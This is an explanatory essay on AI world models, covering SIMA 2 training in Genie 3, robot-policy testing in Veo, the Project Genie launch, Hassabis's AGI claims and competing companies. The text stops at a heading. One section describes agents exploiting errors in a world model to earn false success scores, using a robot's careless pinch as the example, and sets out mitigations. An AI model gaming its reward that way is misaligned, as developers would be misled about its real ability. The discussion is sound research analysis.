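In November 2025, Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025) called the new version of its SIMA agent a significant step towards AGI. The SIMA Team (2025) published the details a month later in a technical report, also titled *SIMA 2*.

The first SIMA turned short instructions like "open the map" into actions. SIMA 2 is a small, fast version of Gemini that the team trained further to operate a keyboard and mouse. It receives the picture on the screen, as a human player does, and no hidden information from the game. Most of its training data came from people playing commercial games, sometimes in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. None of this initial training took place in Genie.

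In games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced players. The players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. SIMA 2 was still clearly weaker than people at combat and gathering resources.

The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in games it had never played. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two, digging up dirt and fighting spiders. Minecraft is a favourable test because Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about it. ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, is less familiar, and SIMA 2 again did better than SIMA 1. The tasks were also hard for people new to the games, who succeeded on their first try about 19 per cent of the time in Minecraft and 32 per cent in ASKA. The team warned against comparing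 people and the agent closely, since people tended to run out of time and the agent tended to explore badly.

Two other results are relevant to the link with AGI. Gemini's skill with text and images did not make it good at acting in a 3D world. Without the extra training, the same small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2 per cent of the game tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 per cent. Learning to act did not improve the model's reasoning either. SIMA 2 scored 8 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15 per cent lower on competition mathematics and nearly 20 per cent lower on graduate-level science questions.

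The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, and they are small compared with the near-total loss of language ability that other researchers have seen after similar training. Still, Google DeepMind defines AGI by performance on cognitive tasks, and this agent got worse at three such tasks while gaining skill in virtual worlds. A different mix of training data might avoid the loss, but the experiment provides no evidence that practice at moving around makes a model better at thinking in general.

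### SIMA 2 practises in Genie 3

The team then put SIMA 2 into photorealistic cities and landscapes generated by Genie 3, at first only to test it. SIMA 2 could find its way to places named in its instructions, though it had trained only in games and research environments. As with the first SIMA, the team judged this from examples and gave no success rate.

The training experiment came next. Genie doesn't set tasks or score attempts, so the team used Gemini models to do both without human help. One proposed tasks that looked achievable from where the agent stood. Another watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recordings. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

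Before using this method in Genie, the team tried it in ASKA, an ordinary game. On a fixed list of tasks, such as putting out a campfire, the agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter. After several rounds, it scored above 50 points on every task, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. Researchers also gave instructions to an agent that had trained on tasks proposed by Gemini. It got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

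In Genie 3, the team trained the agent on tasks in urban worlds, including the search for the lollipop, and kept natural worlds for the final test. Most tasks involved finding the way to something. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones, such as walking to a red mushroom. The announcement called this "a major milestone", while the technical report more cautiously described a "first preliminary working example".

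The most direct evidence for Google DeepMind's second claim is that an agent practised in Genie's worlds and got better at tasks in scenes it had not practised in. But Genie 3 generated both the training and test worlds, so anything the agent learned that is true only in Genie would have helped it in both.

Genie 3 has no game engine to fix the lollipop's position in advance. It generates whatever is plausible when the agent turns towards a shelf, and lollipops are plausible on most shelves in a sweet shop. An agent could therefore score well by moving briskly and looking around, without learning to search methodically. The published results don't rule this out. The SIMA Team could have tested for it by putting the trained agent back into ASKA or Minecraft to see whether it had improved there too.

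### Testing robots in a video model

In December 2025, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which examined whether a video model could predict how well a real robot's policy would work. The study covered only testing, not training, and its simulator used Veo 2, Google's video generator, rather than Genie.

The team trained Veo 2 further on recordings of robots to generate what a robot's cameras would show, given an image of the scene and a series of planned arm positions. It generated four camera views at once because the robot's policies needed all four. These policies were *vision-language-action* models. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, says such models turn what a robot sees and an instruction directly into movements.

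The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. They ran each version in the simulator and on the real robot, with more than 1,600 real trials in total. People watched the eight-second simulated episodes and marked each as a success or a failure.

A simulator can be useful even if its scores are too low, provided it puts the policies in the right order. To measure this, the team used a quantity called mean maximum rank violation:

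$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}].$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. For each policy, the formula takes the largest ranking error involving it, measured by the difference between the two policies' real success rates, and then averages these errors across all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 60 and 50 per cent of the time on the real robot, and the simulator predicts 50, 30 and 35 per cent. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.10. The result is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.07, where 0 would be a perfect ranking. The predictions are also far too low, but this does not affect the result.

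In familiar scenes, the Veo simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were consistently too low. The team then edited the starting image to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an object the policy had never handled, and built the same scenes in the laboratory. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that adding toys would lower the success rate least and that having to pick up a new object would lower it most. Across these changes, the rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though the correlation is a rough figure because it comes from only a handful of conditions. With new objects, all the policies did badly and the simulator's predictions did not clearly separate them.

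The videos also showed why a policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana. In scenes designed to be hazardous, it touched a person's hand while grabbing a block and closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the Gemini Robotics Team rebuilt these two scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. Finding such behaviour in a simulator is safer than finding it beside a person, and is so far the best-supported use of Google's generated worlds.

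The simulator still made mistakes. It handled small objects poorly, and sometimes a new object appeared while the gripper was touching another. Errors like this can spoil a good attempt, which would fit the low predicted scores. They would matter more in training, because a policy could learn to exploit them. None of the eight policies had been trained in the simulator, so this could not have happened here.

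### From a video model to a real robot

Agents trained in simulation usually perform worse in the physical world, a loss researchers call the *sim-to-real gap*. Part of the gap is visual, because a kitchen in a conventional simulator does not look like a kitchen seen through a robot's camera. The Gemini Robotics Team notes that closing this visual gap can take months of expert work. Other parts are physical. Cloth, liquids and crowded surfaces are hard to simulate, and a small error in simulated friction can lead a robot to drop a cup.

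A world model trained on real video has an advantage in appearance, but it is not guaranteed to simulate friction correctly. In February 2026, *World-Gymnast* tested which matters more. A vision-language-action policy practised in a video world model trained on real robot recordings, while a model that understands images and text judged its attempts. The researchers then tested the policies on a real robot in the standard Bridge set-up. The policy that had practised in the world model did up to 18 times as well as one trained only to imitate demonstrations, and up to twice as well as one trained in a software simulator.

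These are best cases, and a ratio can make a small success look large. A rise from 1 to 18 per cent is an eighteenfold improvement, as is a rise from 5 to 90. The comparison with the software simulator is more informative because it compares a generated world with the established alternative by how the robot performs in reality. No published Genie study has done this. The policy could also practise in new scenes and with new instructions, as Google DeepMind hopes agents will do in Genie.

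*VLAW* (2026), from the same month, shows that this approach still depends on real-world data. Its method alternates between improving the policy and improving the world model, which it corrects using recordings of the policy's own attempts at tasks. Performance rose consistently on several tasks that involve a lot of contact between the robot and objects. But the model's high accuracy was on the tasks that had supplied the recordings, and the researchers tested only five categories of task. A sixth might require new data. The method is therefore far from providing an unlimited supply of worlds, though it may still need much less robot time than training without a simulator.

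*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* lists several more systems from 2025 and 2026 that train robot policies with world models, including RISE, WMPO and World-VLA-Loop. The general idea behind Google DeepMind's second claim therefore has support from outside the company. But the world models in *World-Gymnast* and *VLAW* respond to a robot's own movements, while Genie 3 responds to a few commands for moving and looking.

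### When training rewards the model's mistakes

All of these methods face a problem that Ha and Schmidhuber encountered in 2018, when their agent learned to exploit errors in the generated world it trained in.

Suppose a robot can lift a cup in two ways. A normal grip works 60 per cent of the time, both in the world model and in reality. A careless pinch almost never works in reality, but the world model was trained on few examples of it and predicts success 95 per cent of the time. An agent that maximises its predicted score will always pinch. More practice makes this worse, because it gives the agent more chances to discover the pinch. A better judge of success doesn't help either, because the generated video does show the cup going up.

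One remedy is to keep the agent close to what people do. Dreamer 4 keeps a frozen copy of the policy that learned from human players, and training penalises the agent for moving away from it. In simplified form, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted score, $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ is the frozen policy and KL measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from it. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule chooses each action with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$.

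If people use the careless pinch once in 1,000 attempts and $\beta$ is 0.3, the agent uses it about 3 times in 1,000. If $\beta$ is 0.03, the agent uses it 99 per cent of the time. A strong enough penalty therefore keeps the agent away from the error, but it would also hold the agent back from a new grip that works better than anything people do, because the rule treats a discovery and a mistake in the model the same way. Dreamer 4's actual training rule counts rewards differently but has the same trade-off.

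Hafner and colleagues also started each practice run from a real recording, which keeps the agent near situations covered by the model's training data. They trained the model's predictions on a representative sample of play, not on the successful stretches used to teach the policy. A model trained mostly on successes might generate success whatever the agent did. The team called such predictions "optimistic generations".

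*VLAW* instead uses recordings of a real robot to correct the model. If the robot tries the careless pinch and drops the cup, the recording becomes training data, and the next version of the model no longer predicts success. This addresses the error itself, but it requires a real robot and somebody to reset the table, and generated worlds were supposed to reduce the need for both.

Neither approach is easy to apply to Genie. Keeping an agent close to human behaviour requires recordings of people doing the task, and none exist for a newly generated world. Correcting the model against reality requires a real counterpart, which an invented sweet shop doesn't have. A developer can still test a sample of skills on a real robot, but that would reveal an error without showing which of thousands of generated worlds caused it.

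### The missing Genie experiment

No published Genie experiment has yet shown that practice in Genie's worlds makes an agent better elsewhere, such as in an ordinary game or on a physical robot. None has compared Genie with existing games or simulators using the same agent and the same amount of practice. Google DeepMind's argument that Genie is a path to AGI also depends on variety, because Genie is meant to provide an unlimited supply of worlds. Testing that would mean training agents in 10, 100 and 1,000 generated worlds and seeing whether their performance elsewhere keeps rising. The SIMA 2 report contains no such comparison.

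The kind of skill being trained also matters, because SIMA 2's tasks in Genie mostly involved navigation, which robots can already learn in other ways. The SIMA Team suggests that a similar agent might eventually control a robot through a keyboard and mouse. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, was open to the idea that SIMA 2 could help robotics but said "the real world is both harder and easier than video games" (*Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*). For example, a home robot never has to learn an unfamiliar crafting menu, but it does have to grip slippery objects such as a wet glass.

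Google still used conventional physics engines for tasks like that in late 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini 4 Argon model taught a four-legged Spot robot to step on the pedal of a bin and throw away a drinks can. The model built a copy of the bin for the robot to train on in MuJoCo, a simulator with explicit rules for force and contact. The same post lists steering video world models among Argon's uses, so the company is pursuing both approaches. Google could compare them in a modest experiment, with half the training on the pedal bin in MuJoCo and half in Genie. Outsiders would find this harder, because Genie 4 was available only to selected testers when it came out in late 2026, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*.

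## The launch of Project Genie in January 2026

Until January 2026, only a limited group of testers could use Genie 3. On 29 January, Google opened the model to paying customers through a web app. At the launch, Google repeated its claim that Genie is a step toward AGI, but it presented no new experiments with agents.

### What subscribers got

In the launch post, Rivas and colleagues described three functions. The first is *world sketching*, in which the user describes a place and a character, or uploads a picture, and chooses whether the character will walk, ride, fly or drive. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, draws a preview that the user can edit. Genie 3 then builds the world from that image, according to the Engadget report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Project Genie Lets You Generate Your Own Interactive Worlds*.

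The second function is exploration. The user moves with four letter keys, jumps with the space bar and turns the camera with the arrow keys. The third is *remixing*, in which the user adds to the prompt behind an existing world.

Each world lasts 60 seconds. Afterwards the user can download a video of the session, but not the world itself. Google warns on the help page *Get started with Project Genie* that the same prompts can produce different results, so the user may not be able to recreate a world.

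At launch, the app was open only to adults in the United States with a Google AI Ultra subscription, which cost about $250 a month. Google later extended access to subscribers worldwide on a $200 plan, according to *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*.

The public version did less than the model Google had shown in August 2025, which could sustain a world for several minutes. The app's time limit ended sessions before the model's visual memory ran out. The app also lacked promptable events, the typed instructions that change a running world.

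Rivas and colleagues also admitted that worlds might not look realistic or follow the prompt, the image or real-world physics, and that characters could be slow to respond or hard to control. By October 2026, Google's help page had added characters that run backwards and scenes that darken over time. It advises users who can't control a character in a real-world scene to try a more game-like version. Google doesn't explain why this helps, but one possible reason is that game footage shows characters responding to a player, which most real-world video does not. Whatever the reason, the advice is in tension with DeepMind's claim about AGI, which depends on the real world.

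### The AGI claim in the launch post

Two product managers and the director of Google's Creative Lab signed the post, which connects Project Genie to AGI in two sentences. They wrote that Google DeepMind had built agents for particular environments such as chess and Go, but that "building AGI requires systems that navigate the diversity of the real world". They continued, "To meet this challenge and support our AGI mission, we developed Genie 3."

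The argument does not explain how Genie 3 would help to meet the challenge. The systems that must cope with the real world are agents, and Genie 3 is not an agent. It helps only if agents train in its worlds, or if what it has learned becomes part of an agent, and Rivas and colleagues mention neither possibility. The Decoder's news report *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* did explain that the long-term goal of such models is to let agents learn from simulated experience as well as from existing data.

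Rivas and colleagues also wrote that Genie 3's consistency "enables the simulation of any real-world scenario", and gave robotics as an example. Later in the post, they acknowledged that its worlds do not always follow real-world physics. Both statements can be true only if a "simulation" just has to look like the scenario, which is enough for animation but not for robotics.

Demis Hassabis announced Project Genie on X without mentioning AGI. He called Genie 3 the world's most advanced world model and said the ability to create playable worlds from a text prompt was "kind of mindblowing really". NDTV's *Google DeepMind's Project Genie Lets You Walk, Fly, Drive Through Imagination* reproduces his post and goes further, describing Genie 3 as a step toward systems that can understand and navigate varied real-world situations.

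### What Hassabis thinks language models lack

Hassabis had made the fuller argument six weeks earlier, on Google DeepMind's own podcast. StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis* (2025) has a transcript. The presenter, Hannah Fry, asked him what a world model can do that a language model can't. He said language models had learned more about the world from text than he had expected. But he thought that much of what people know about space and mechanics is rarely written down, and that some things, such as smells or the angles of a robot's motors, are very hard to put into words. A recipe tells a cook to pour the milk, for example, but not how to tilt the wrist as the carton empties. He said robots would need this kind of knowledge, and so would an assistant in smart glasses that accompanies someone through the day.

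He then proposed testing whether a model has such knowledge by seeing if it can generate a realistic world. If it can, he argued, it must in some sense have captured how that world works. He therefore regards Genie and the video generator Veo as steps towards general world models.

Fry asked how to avoid physics that looks plausible but is wrong. Hassabis agreed that this was a problem. His team was building physics tests from simple scenes made in game engines, such as balls rolling down tracks, to check whether the models had learned Newton's laws. So far the models had learned only approximations. The results looked realistic at a casual glance, he said, but were "not accurate enough yet to rely on for, say, robotics".

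For example, a ball released on a gentle slope might roll 10 centimetres after one second, 40 after two and 90 after three, because the distance grows with the square of the time. Few viewers would object to a video in which it rolled 10, 36 and 75 centimetres, but after three seconds a robot that had learned from the video would reach 15 centimetres away from the ball.

Hassabis also thought that putting SIMA into Genie's worlds could start a training loop with almost unlimited examples, in which the system would set and solve millions of increasingly difficult tasks. By then, the company had published only its first small experiment of this kind.

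When Fry asked which of the company's systems came closest to his vision of AGI, Hassabis started with Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that had impressed him by labelling the parts of an aeroplane in a picture. He mentioned Genie and SIMA next. He said the combined model he had predicted in August might be a candidate for "proto-AGI". In a mid-January CNBC interview, summarised in The Tech Download's *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026), he repeated his prediction that world models and language models would converge. No such combined model existed when Project Genie launched, so Project Genie's contribution to general intelligence was still a plan.

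### Essential, or a second route

Hassabis made his strongest statement about world models in January 2026 at Davos, the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him there for the Big Technology podcast and published the conversation on the day Project Genie launched (Kantrowitz, 2026). In the full text, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Hassabis said that a system that understands the mechanics and causes of the physical world would be "essential for AGI" because it would allow AI to make long-term plans. He said people do this easily, for example when they spend four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years' time. A robot would similarly need to imagine many possible courses of action before choosing one.

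This argument supports putting a world model inside an agent, but it gives little support to a model that works like Genie. At 24 frames a second, simulating ten years would take about 7.6 billion frames. People planning a career skip from one important event to the next, such as passing an exam or applying for a job, and ignore almost everything in between. MuZero, the company's game-playing program, came closer to this by predicting only what mattered for its next moves, though it still predicted one move at a time.

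At the same meeting, Hassabis described a more conditional role for world models while on a panel with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei expected AI to advance quickly because models that are good at coding and AI research would help build their successors. In the transcript published by the World Economic Forum, Hassabis says that world models and continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training, will need to work if self-improvement "doesn't sort of deliver the goods on its own". This implies that AI might reach AGI without anyone first solving world models. The two statements are compatible if a self-improving AI would develop a world model for itself, but Hassabis didn't say that it would.

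He told Kantrowitz that AGI probably needed one or two more breakthroughs, and suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and better long-term reasoning and planning. World models were again not on his list, though they could help with reasoning and planning. He was certain only that large foundation models, the broadly trained systems behind products like Gemini, would be a key component of AGI.

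The strength of Hassabis's claim also depends on what he means by AGI. He told Kantrowitz that it would have to show every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity to devise a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence, such as that of elite athletes. This is far more demanding than the Competent level in the company's published definition, which requires only median skill in most cognitive tasks. An AGI with an athlete's physical skill would almost certainly need some model of how bodies and objects move, but the claim is much harder to defend if AGI means only the Competent level.

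Hassabis's forecast changed little during these months. In November 2025, Google executives were still predicting AGI in five to ten years, according to a summary of the *Hard Fork* podcast episode *Google's Gemini 3 Is Here* (2025). Hassabis gave the same range on the company podcast in December and in both Davos conversations. On the Davos panel, the moderator reminded him that a year earlier he had put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50 per cent, and he replied that he was still on about the same timeline. The two forecasts do not quite match, because the end of the decade was less than five years away.

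In May 2026, Demis Hassabis told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He cited the progress of AI agents as a sign that the industry had found the right technical path.

### Why Google released it

Google's staff gave reporters more practical reasons for the launch. Diego Rivas, one of the product managers who signed the post, told Jay Peters of The Verge that the launch was "really for us to actually learn about new use cases". Peters's article, *Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*, reports that the company was excited about using Genie to visualise film scenes and for interactive teaching, and that it might also help robots navigate. Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads the Genie work, told Peters that Project Genie was not yet a finished product for everyday use.

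TechCrunch reported that Google also wanted to gather training data. Recordings of people using the app would include the key they pressed at each moment, which ordinary web video lacks. Because Genie generated the pictures, the recordings can't be used to train it on how a real ball rolls, but Google could use them to learn what people ask for and where the controls fail.

In an interview with Google after the launch, Jack Parker-Holder, the other co-lead, put agent training first among the uses of world models. He also imagined a teacher leading a bored class through ancient Rome and stopping to ask a passer-by what was going on, or a person safely learning what firefighting is like. Fruchter said that early testers were exploring ideas for games and that film-makers wanted to try new settings. He hoped for a new medium between films and games.

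These uses make different demands on the model. A film-maker needs a burning building that looks right, while a trainee firefighter or an AI agent needs one in which the fire spreads as it would in reality. If Google improved Genie mainly in response to what subscribers enjoyed, it could make the worlds more attractive without making them better for training.

### What the first testers found

Peters tried two worlds that Google had designed. In Rollerball, he steered a blue ball across snow while it left a trail of paint. Genie sometimes failed to show paint where the ball had already been, and sometimes the ball stopped painting for no reason. In Backyard Racetrack, part of the track turned into grass near the end of the minute. He also found the delay between pressing a key and seeing the result frustrating, though he thought his office Wi-Fi might be part of the cause. At times he could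 move the camera but not the character.

The missing paint is the most informative of these failures because Google DeepMind had demonstrated Genie 3's memory with painted marks that stayed in place. In Peters's test, the model failed to preserve paint within the minute that its memory was supposed to cover. One reporter's attempts can't show how often this happens, but they show that not every session matched the company's recordings.

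Peters had more fun making imitations of Nintendo games. In his version of *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, the hero, Link, surprised him by opening a paraglider. Peters suggested that Genie had probably learned this from videos in which players jump and then glide. If so, Genie was predicting what players usually do as well as how the world responds. That could mislead an agent in training by giving it credit for a move the model made.

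The imitations also raised copyright questions. Genie refused a prompt that named characters from the game series *Kingdom Hearts*. When Peters described them without their names, the app showed a preview with obvious lookalikes but then blocked the world itself. Shortly before he published, it also stopped making worlds based on *Super Mario 64*, citing the interests of "third-party content providers". Rivas told him that Google had trained Genie 3 "primarily on publicly available data from the web", which allows for the synthetic data from game engines that Hassabis had mentioned the previous September.

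Peters concluded that Genie was better than some AI-generated worlds he had tried in 2025 but much worse than a game made by people. A later column in The Verge said that Genie could barely generate "even remotely interesting experiences" and that users could not move its worlds into an ordinary game engine. HotHardware's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here* called Genie an impressive technical achievement compared with AI-generated copies of *Doom* and *Minecraft* that hardly keep track of their surroundings.

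Some of Peters's complaints matter less for training agents. He disliked the lack of goals and scores, but in the SIMA 2 experiment Gemini models set the tasks and judged the attempts. The delay may also be shorter for an agent that runs in the same data centre as Genie. The vanishing paint and the track that became grass are more serious, because an agent can't learn to follow a route that changes when it looks away.

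### The fall in video-game shares

On Friday 30 January, the day after the launch, shares in several video-game companies fell sharply. The Reuters report *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (Kachwala, 2026) gives the losses in afternoon trading, and The Verge's *Video game company stock prices dip* gives the closing prices.

| Company | Business | Fall by the afternoon | Fall at the close | Closing price |
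|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | Game engine | 21% | 24.22% | $29.10 |
| Roblox | Online gaming platform | Over 12% | 13.17% | $65.76 |
| Take-Two | Publisher of *Grand Theft Auto* | 10% | 7.93% | $220.30 |

Unity's shares fell from the previous day's close of $38.40 to a low of $27.80, a drop of about 28 per cent, according to prices in VGC's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped*. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) reports that Nintendo's shares fell by around 8.7 per cent and then partly recovered.

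According to Kachwala, investors sold because they feared that studios might have to change how they make games if anyone could create an interactive world from a prompt. Many industry observers thought investors had overreacted. Dylan Becker, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, called the concerns "overblown". PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares* quoted Andrew Green, chief executive of Storygrounds, as saying the reaction "tells you everything about how little Wall Street understands games". PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors* was unsure whether Genie had caused the fall, but said that selling because of it would be "awfully premature".

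The timing of the fall in share prices supports the sceptics. Google had shown Genie 3 almost six months earlier, with longer sessions and more features, so investors learned nothing on 29 January about what the technology could do at its best. But customers could now use it, and videos of imitation Nintendo games were circulating. Share prices can fall because of what investors expect from a later version, but here they were worried about the cost of making games, so the fall provides no evidence about whether Genie brings AGI closer.

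Take-Two's president, Karl Slatoff, said that "Genie is not a game engine", as quoted by GamingOnLinux (2026). He found the technology exciting but thought it looked more like "procedurally generated interactive video", meaning video that a program creates as the viewer moves. Slatoff had an obvious reason to reassure shareholders, but Google took a similar position at GDC 2026, a conference for game developers. It said that it had not built Project Genie for making video games, as Wccftech reported, though it still encouraged developers to experiment with it.

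## The competition to build world models

Investors treated Project Genie as a threat to game companies, while technology reporters described it as part of a competition among AI companies. In the week after the launch, The Information's *China's Response To Google's Genie* (2026) placed Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese company Tencent "in a race to develop more capable world models". The article was mainly about PixVerse, a start-up backed by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. PixVerse had shown a "real-time world model" called R1 a few weeks before Project Genie opened, and was already preparing an update.

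The Week's *Why is Elon Musk's xAI joining the 'world models' race* (2025) called the competition a race the October before Project Genie launched. In June 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *"After LLMs"... Fierce Competition in World Models That Understand the Real World* (2026) also counted two Korean companies among the competitors: NC AI, which runs a government-backed project on AI for physical tasks, and Naver, which has built a model of Seoul. Some reporters didn't compare Google with its competitors. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, for example, named no rivals in its launch report and described Project Genie as a way for Google to collect feedback and data.

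Most of the other companies developing world models describe their goals differently from Google DeepMind, and several of them build something quite unlike Genie. The Asia Business Daily reported that the big AI companies had judged that world models were "a stepping stone toward artificial general intelligence", but that is Google DeepMind's phrase, and the only executive the newspaper quotes is Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. He called world models "a key part of advancing toward AGI" and said that high-level reasoning has to take account of both the physical world and text.

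### World Labs and scenes that stay put

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, founded World Labs in 2024. Her case for the company starts from a weakness that Demis Hassabis also describes, which is that language models are eloquent but have no grounding in the physical world. Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026) quotes her calling them "wordsmiths in the dark". She wants AI to have *spatial intelligence*, the ability to perceive, generate and reason about three-dimensional places. She does not present this as a route to AGI, and in October 2024 she said publicly that she didn't know what the term meant.

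Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs have each raised roughly $1 billion from investors, according to *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026).

World Labs released its first product, Marble, in November 2025. A user supplies text, photographs, video or a rough 3D layout, and Marble returns a scene that the user can keep. It can store the scene as *Gaussian splats*, a large collection of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a fixed position, size, colour and opacity. To draw one pixel, a program finds the blobs along that line of sight, sorts them from near to far and blends their colours:

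$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j).$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity, from 0 for invisible to 1 for solid. The product is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front. If a red curtain with opacity 0.6 hangs in front of a solid blue wall, the pixel is 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue.

Someone who leaves this room and comes back an hour later sees the same curtain, because the program still has the same list of blobs and repeats the same calculation. Genie 3 keeps no such list and has only about a minute of visual memory.

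But splats record only how a place looks at one moment. They have no weight or hinges, so a cupboard door made of splats won't open. A developer who wants a robot to practise on that cupboard can export the scene's surfaces to a physics engine, but then has to specify which parts move and how. Marble can supply many places for an agent to explore, but developers must do much of the work of making them behave like real ones. Genie can generate a view of the door opening, though the movement may be wrong.

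World Labs announced a broader model, Atlas, on 1 September 2026. ZDNet Korea's *World Labs unveils Atlas, an AI that makes 3D spaces from a few photos* (2026), a summary published with the help of AI tools, describes Atlas as a single model that handles text, images, video and 3D data. Like Genie 2, Atlas is a diffusion model that generates its output piece by piece.

Its most distinctive function is to show a scene from a camera position that the user chooses. Given photographs $I_1,\dots,I_n$ and a camera position $c$, it in effect estimates

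$$P(o \mid I_1,\dots,I_n,\ c),$$

where $o$ is the view from that position. By moving $c$ along a path, a user can make up to a minute of video at 1440p, twice the 720p height of Genie 3's picture. Atlas can also reconstruct a real place from anything between one photograph and several dozen. It then exports the result as splats or as a *point cloud*, a set of coloured dots in space. Where no photograph shows what is behind the sofa, it invents something plausible.

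The formula has a camera position where Genie's has an action. This difference is important because moving a camera changes only what the viewer sees, while an agent that pushes a cup changes the room. Atlas does model scenes that change over time, and World Labs uses this ability to re-film existing video from new angles and also offers it for robot simulation. Atlas produces both images and geometry, so it fits both of the categories, renderer and simulator, that the company's own essay distinguished.

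World Labs reports that Atlas beats models built only for 3D reconstruction, and that it improved as the company trained it with more computing power. Outsiders have had little chance to check these claims, because only some partners and approved applicants could use Atlas at launch.

### Tesla's simulated drives

Tesla needs to test new driving software without putting it on the road. It has a huge stock of recorded drives, but a recording doesn't change when the software drives differently. Suppose the old software waited behind a parked lorry and a new version pulls out to pass it. The recording still shows the back of the lorry, so Tesla can't tell from it whether the new version would have hit an oncoming van.

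In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, presented a *neural world simulator* that deals with this problem. A test starts from the camera images of a real drive. The driving software chooses the steering and speed, the simulator generates what the car's eight cameras would show next, and the cycle repeats with the new images. Elluswamy said that Tesla could also add hazards, such as a car cutting in, and that the same approach worked for Optimus, the company's humanoid robot.

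This is a world model in the same outward sense as Genie. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, uses a similar simulator built on Genie 3. The simulator generates laser sensor readings as well as camera images (Waymo, 2026; Choo).

Tesla's simulator could still give the wrong answer about the lorry. Human drivers mostly pull out when they can see that the oncoming driver will give way. A model trained on their recordings may predict that pulling out makes other drivers give way, and so generate a van that always brakes. Software that pulls out recklessly would then look safe. Tesla can check for this kind of error by comparing the simulator's predictions with what happened in millions of real drives.

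Tesla trains Optimus partly on the same kind of data. According to a report from the Korean research institute ETRI, Tesla trains the robot on video from its cars and on recordings that factory workers make of their own tasks while wearing augmented-reality glasses. ETRI also reports that the training was to run on the supercomputer of xAI, which Musk also leads. Some articles therefore list Tesla and xAI as two competitors even though the companies planned to share equipment.

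Tesla's robots have been slow to reach customers. The company's shares fell 14.5 per cent on 23 July 2026 after disappointing quarterly results. Lee Jeong-hyeon (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *Tesla shares plunge 14 per cent after 'earnings shock'*, reported that production of Tesla's Optimus robot and its driverless taxi, the Cybercab, was growing more slowly than expected. Slow production may have nothing to do with the simulator, but a company can have a good world model and still be far from selling many robots.

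### xAI's promised game

xAI had less to show. The Week reported in October 2025 that it was working on world models trained on videos and data from robots, and had hired two researchers with experience of such models from Nvidia. Sacra's *xAI is building "world models" for gaming and robotics*, which cites the *Financial Times*, names them as Zeeshan Patel and Ethan He. Musk had also said that xAI's game studio would release a "great AI-generated game" by the end of 2026.

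A game would be an easier first product than a robot, since players forgive a ball that bounces oddly. But an "AI-generated" game could be an ordinary game, running on an ordinary engine, whose code and artwork were made with AI, or it could be one in which a model generates the pictures in response to each key press. Only the second kind would compete directly with Genie. xAI's best-known video product, Grok Imagine, makes short finished clips from a prompt, so it is closer to Google's Veo than to Genie.

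Musk talks about AGI in connection with language models rather than world models. In the same month as the reports about world models, he gave Grok 5, the planned next version of xAI's chatbot model, a 10 per cent chance of achieving AGI. The evidence that xAI is competing to build world models has consisted of two hires and a promise, which show interest but not how good its technology is.

### Nvidia sells to the other runners

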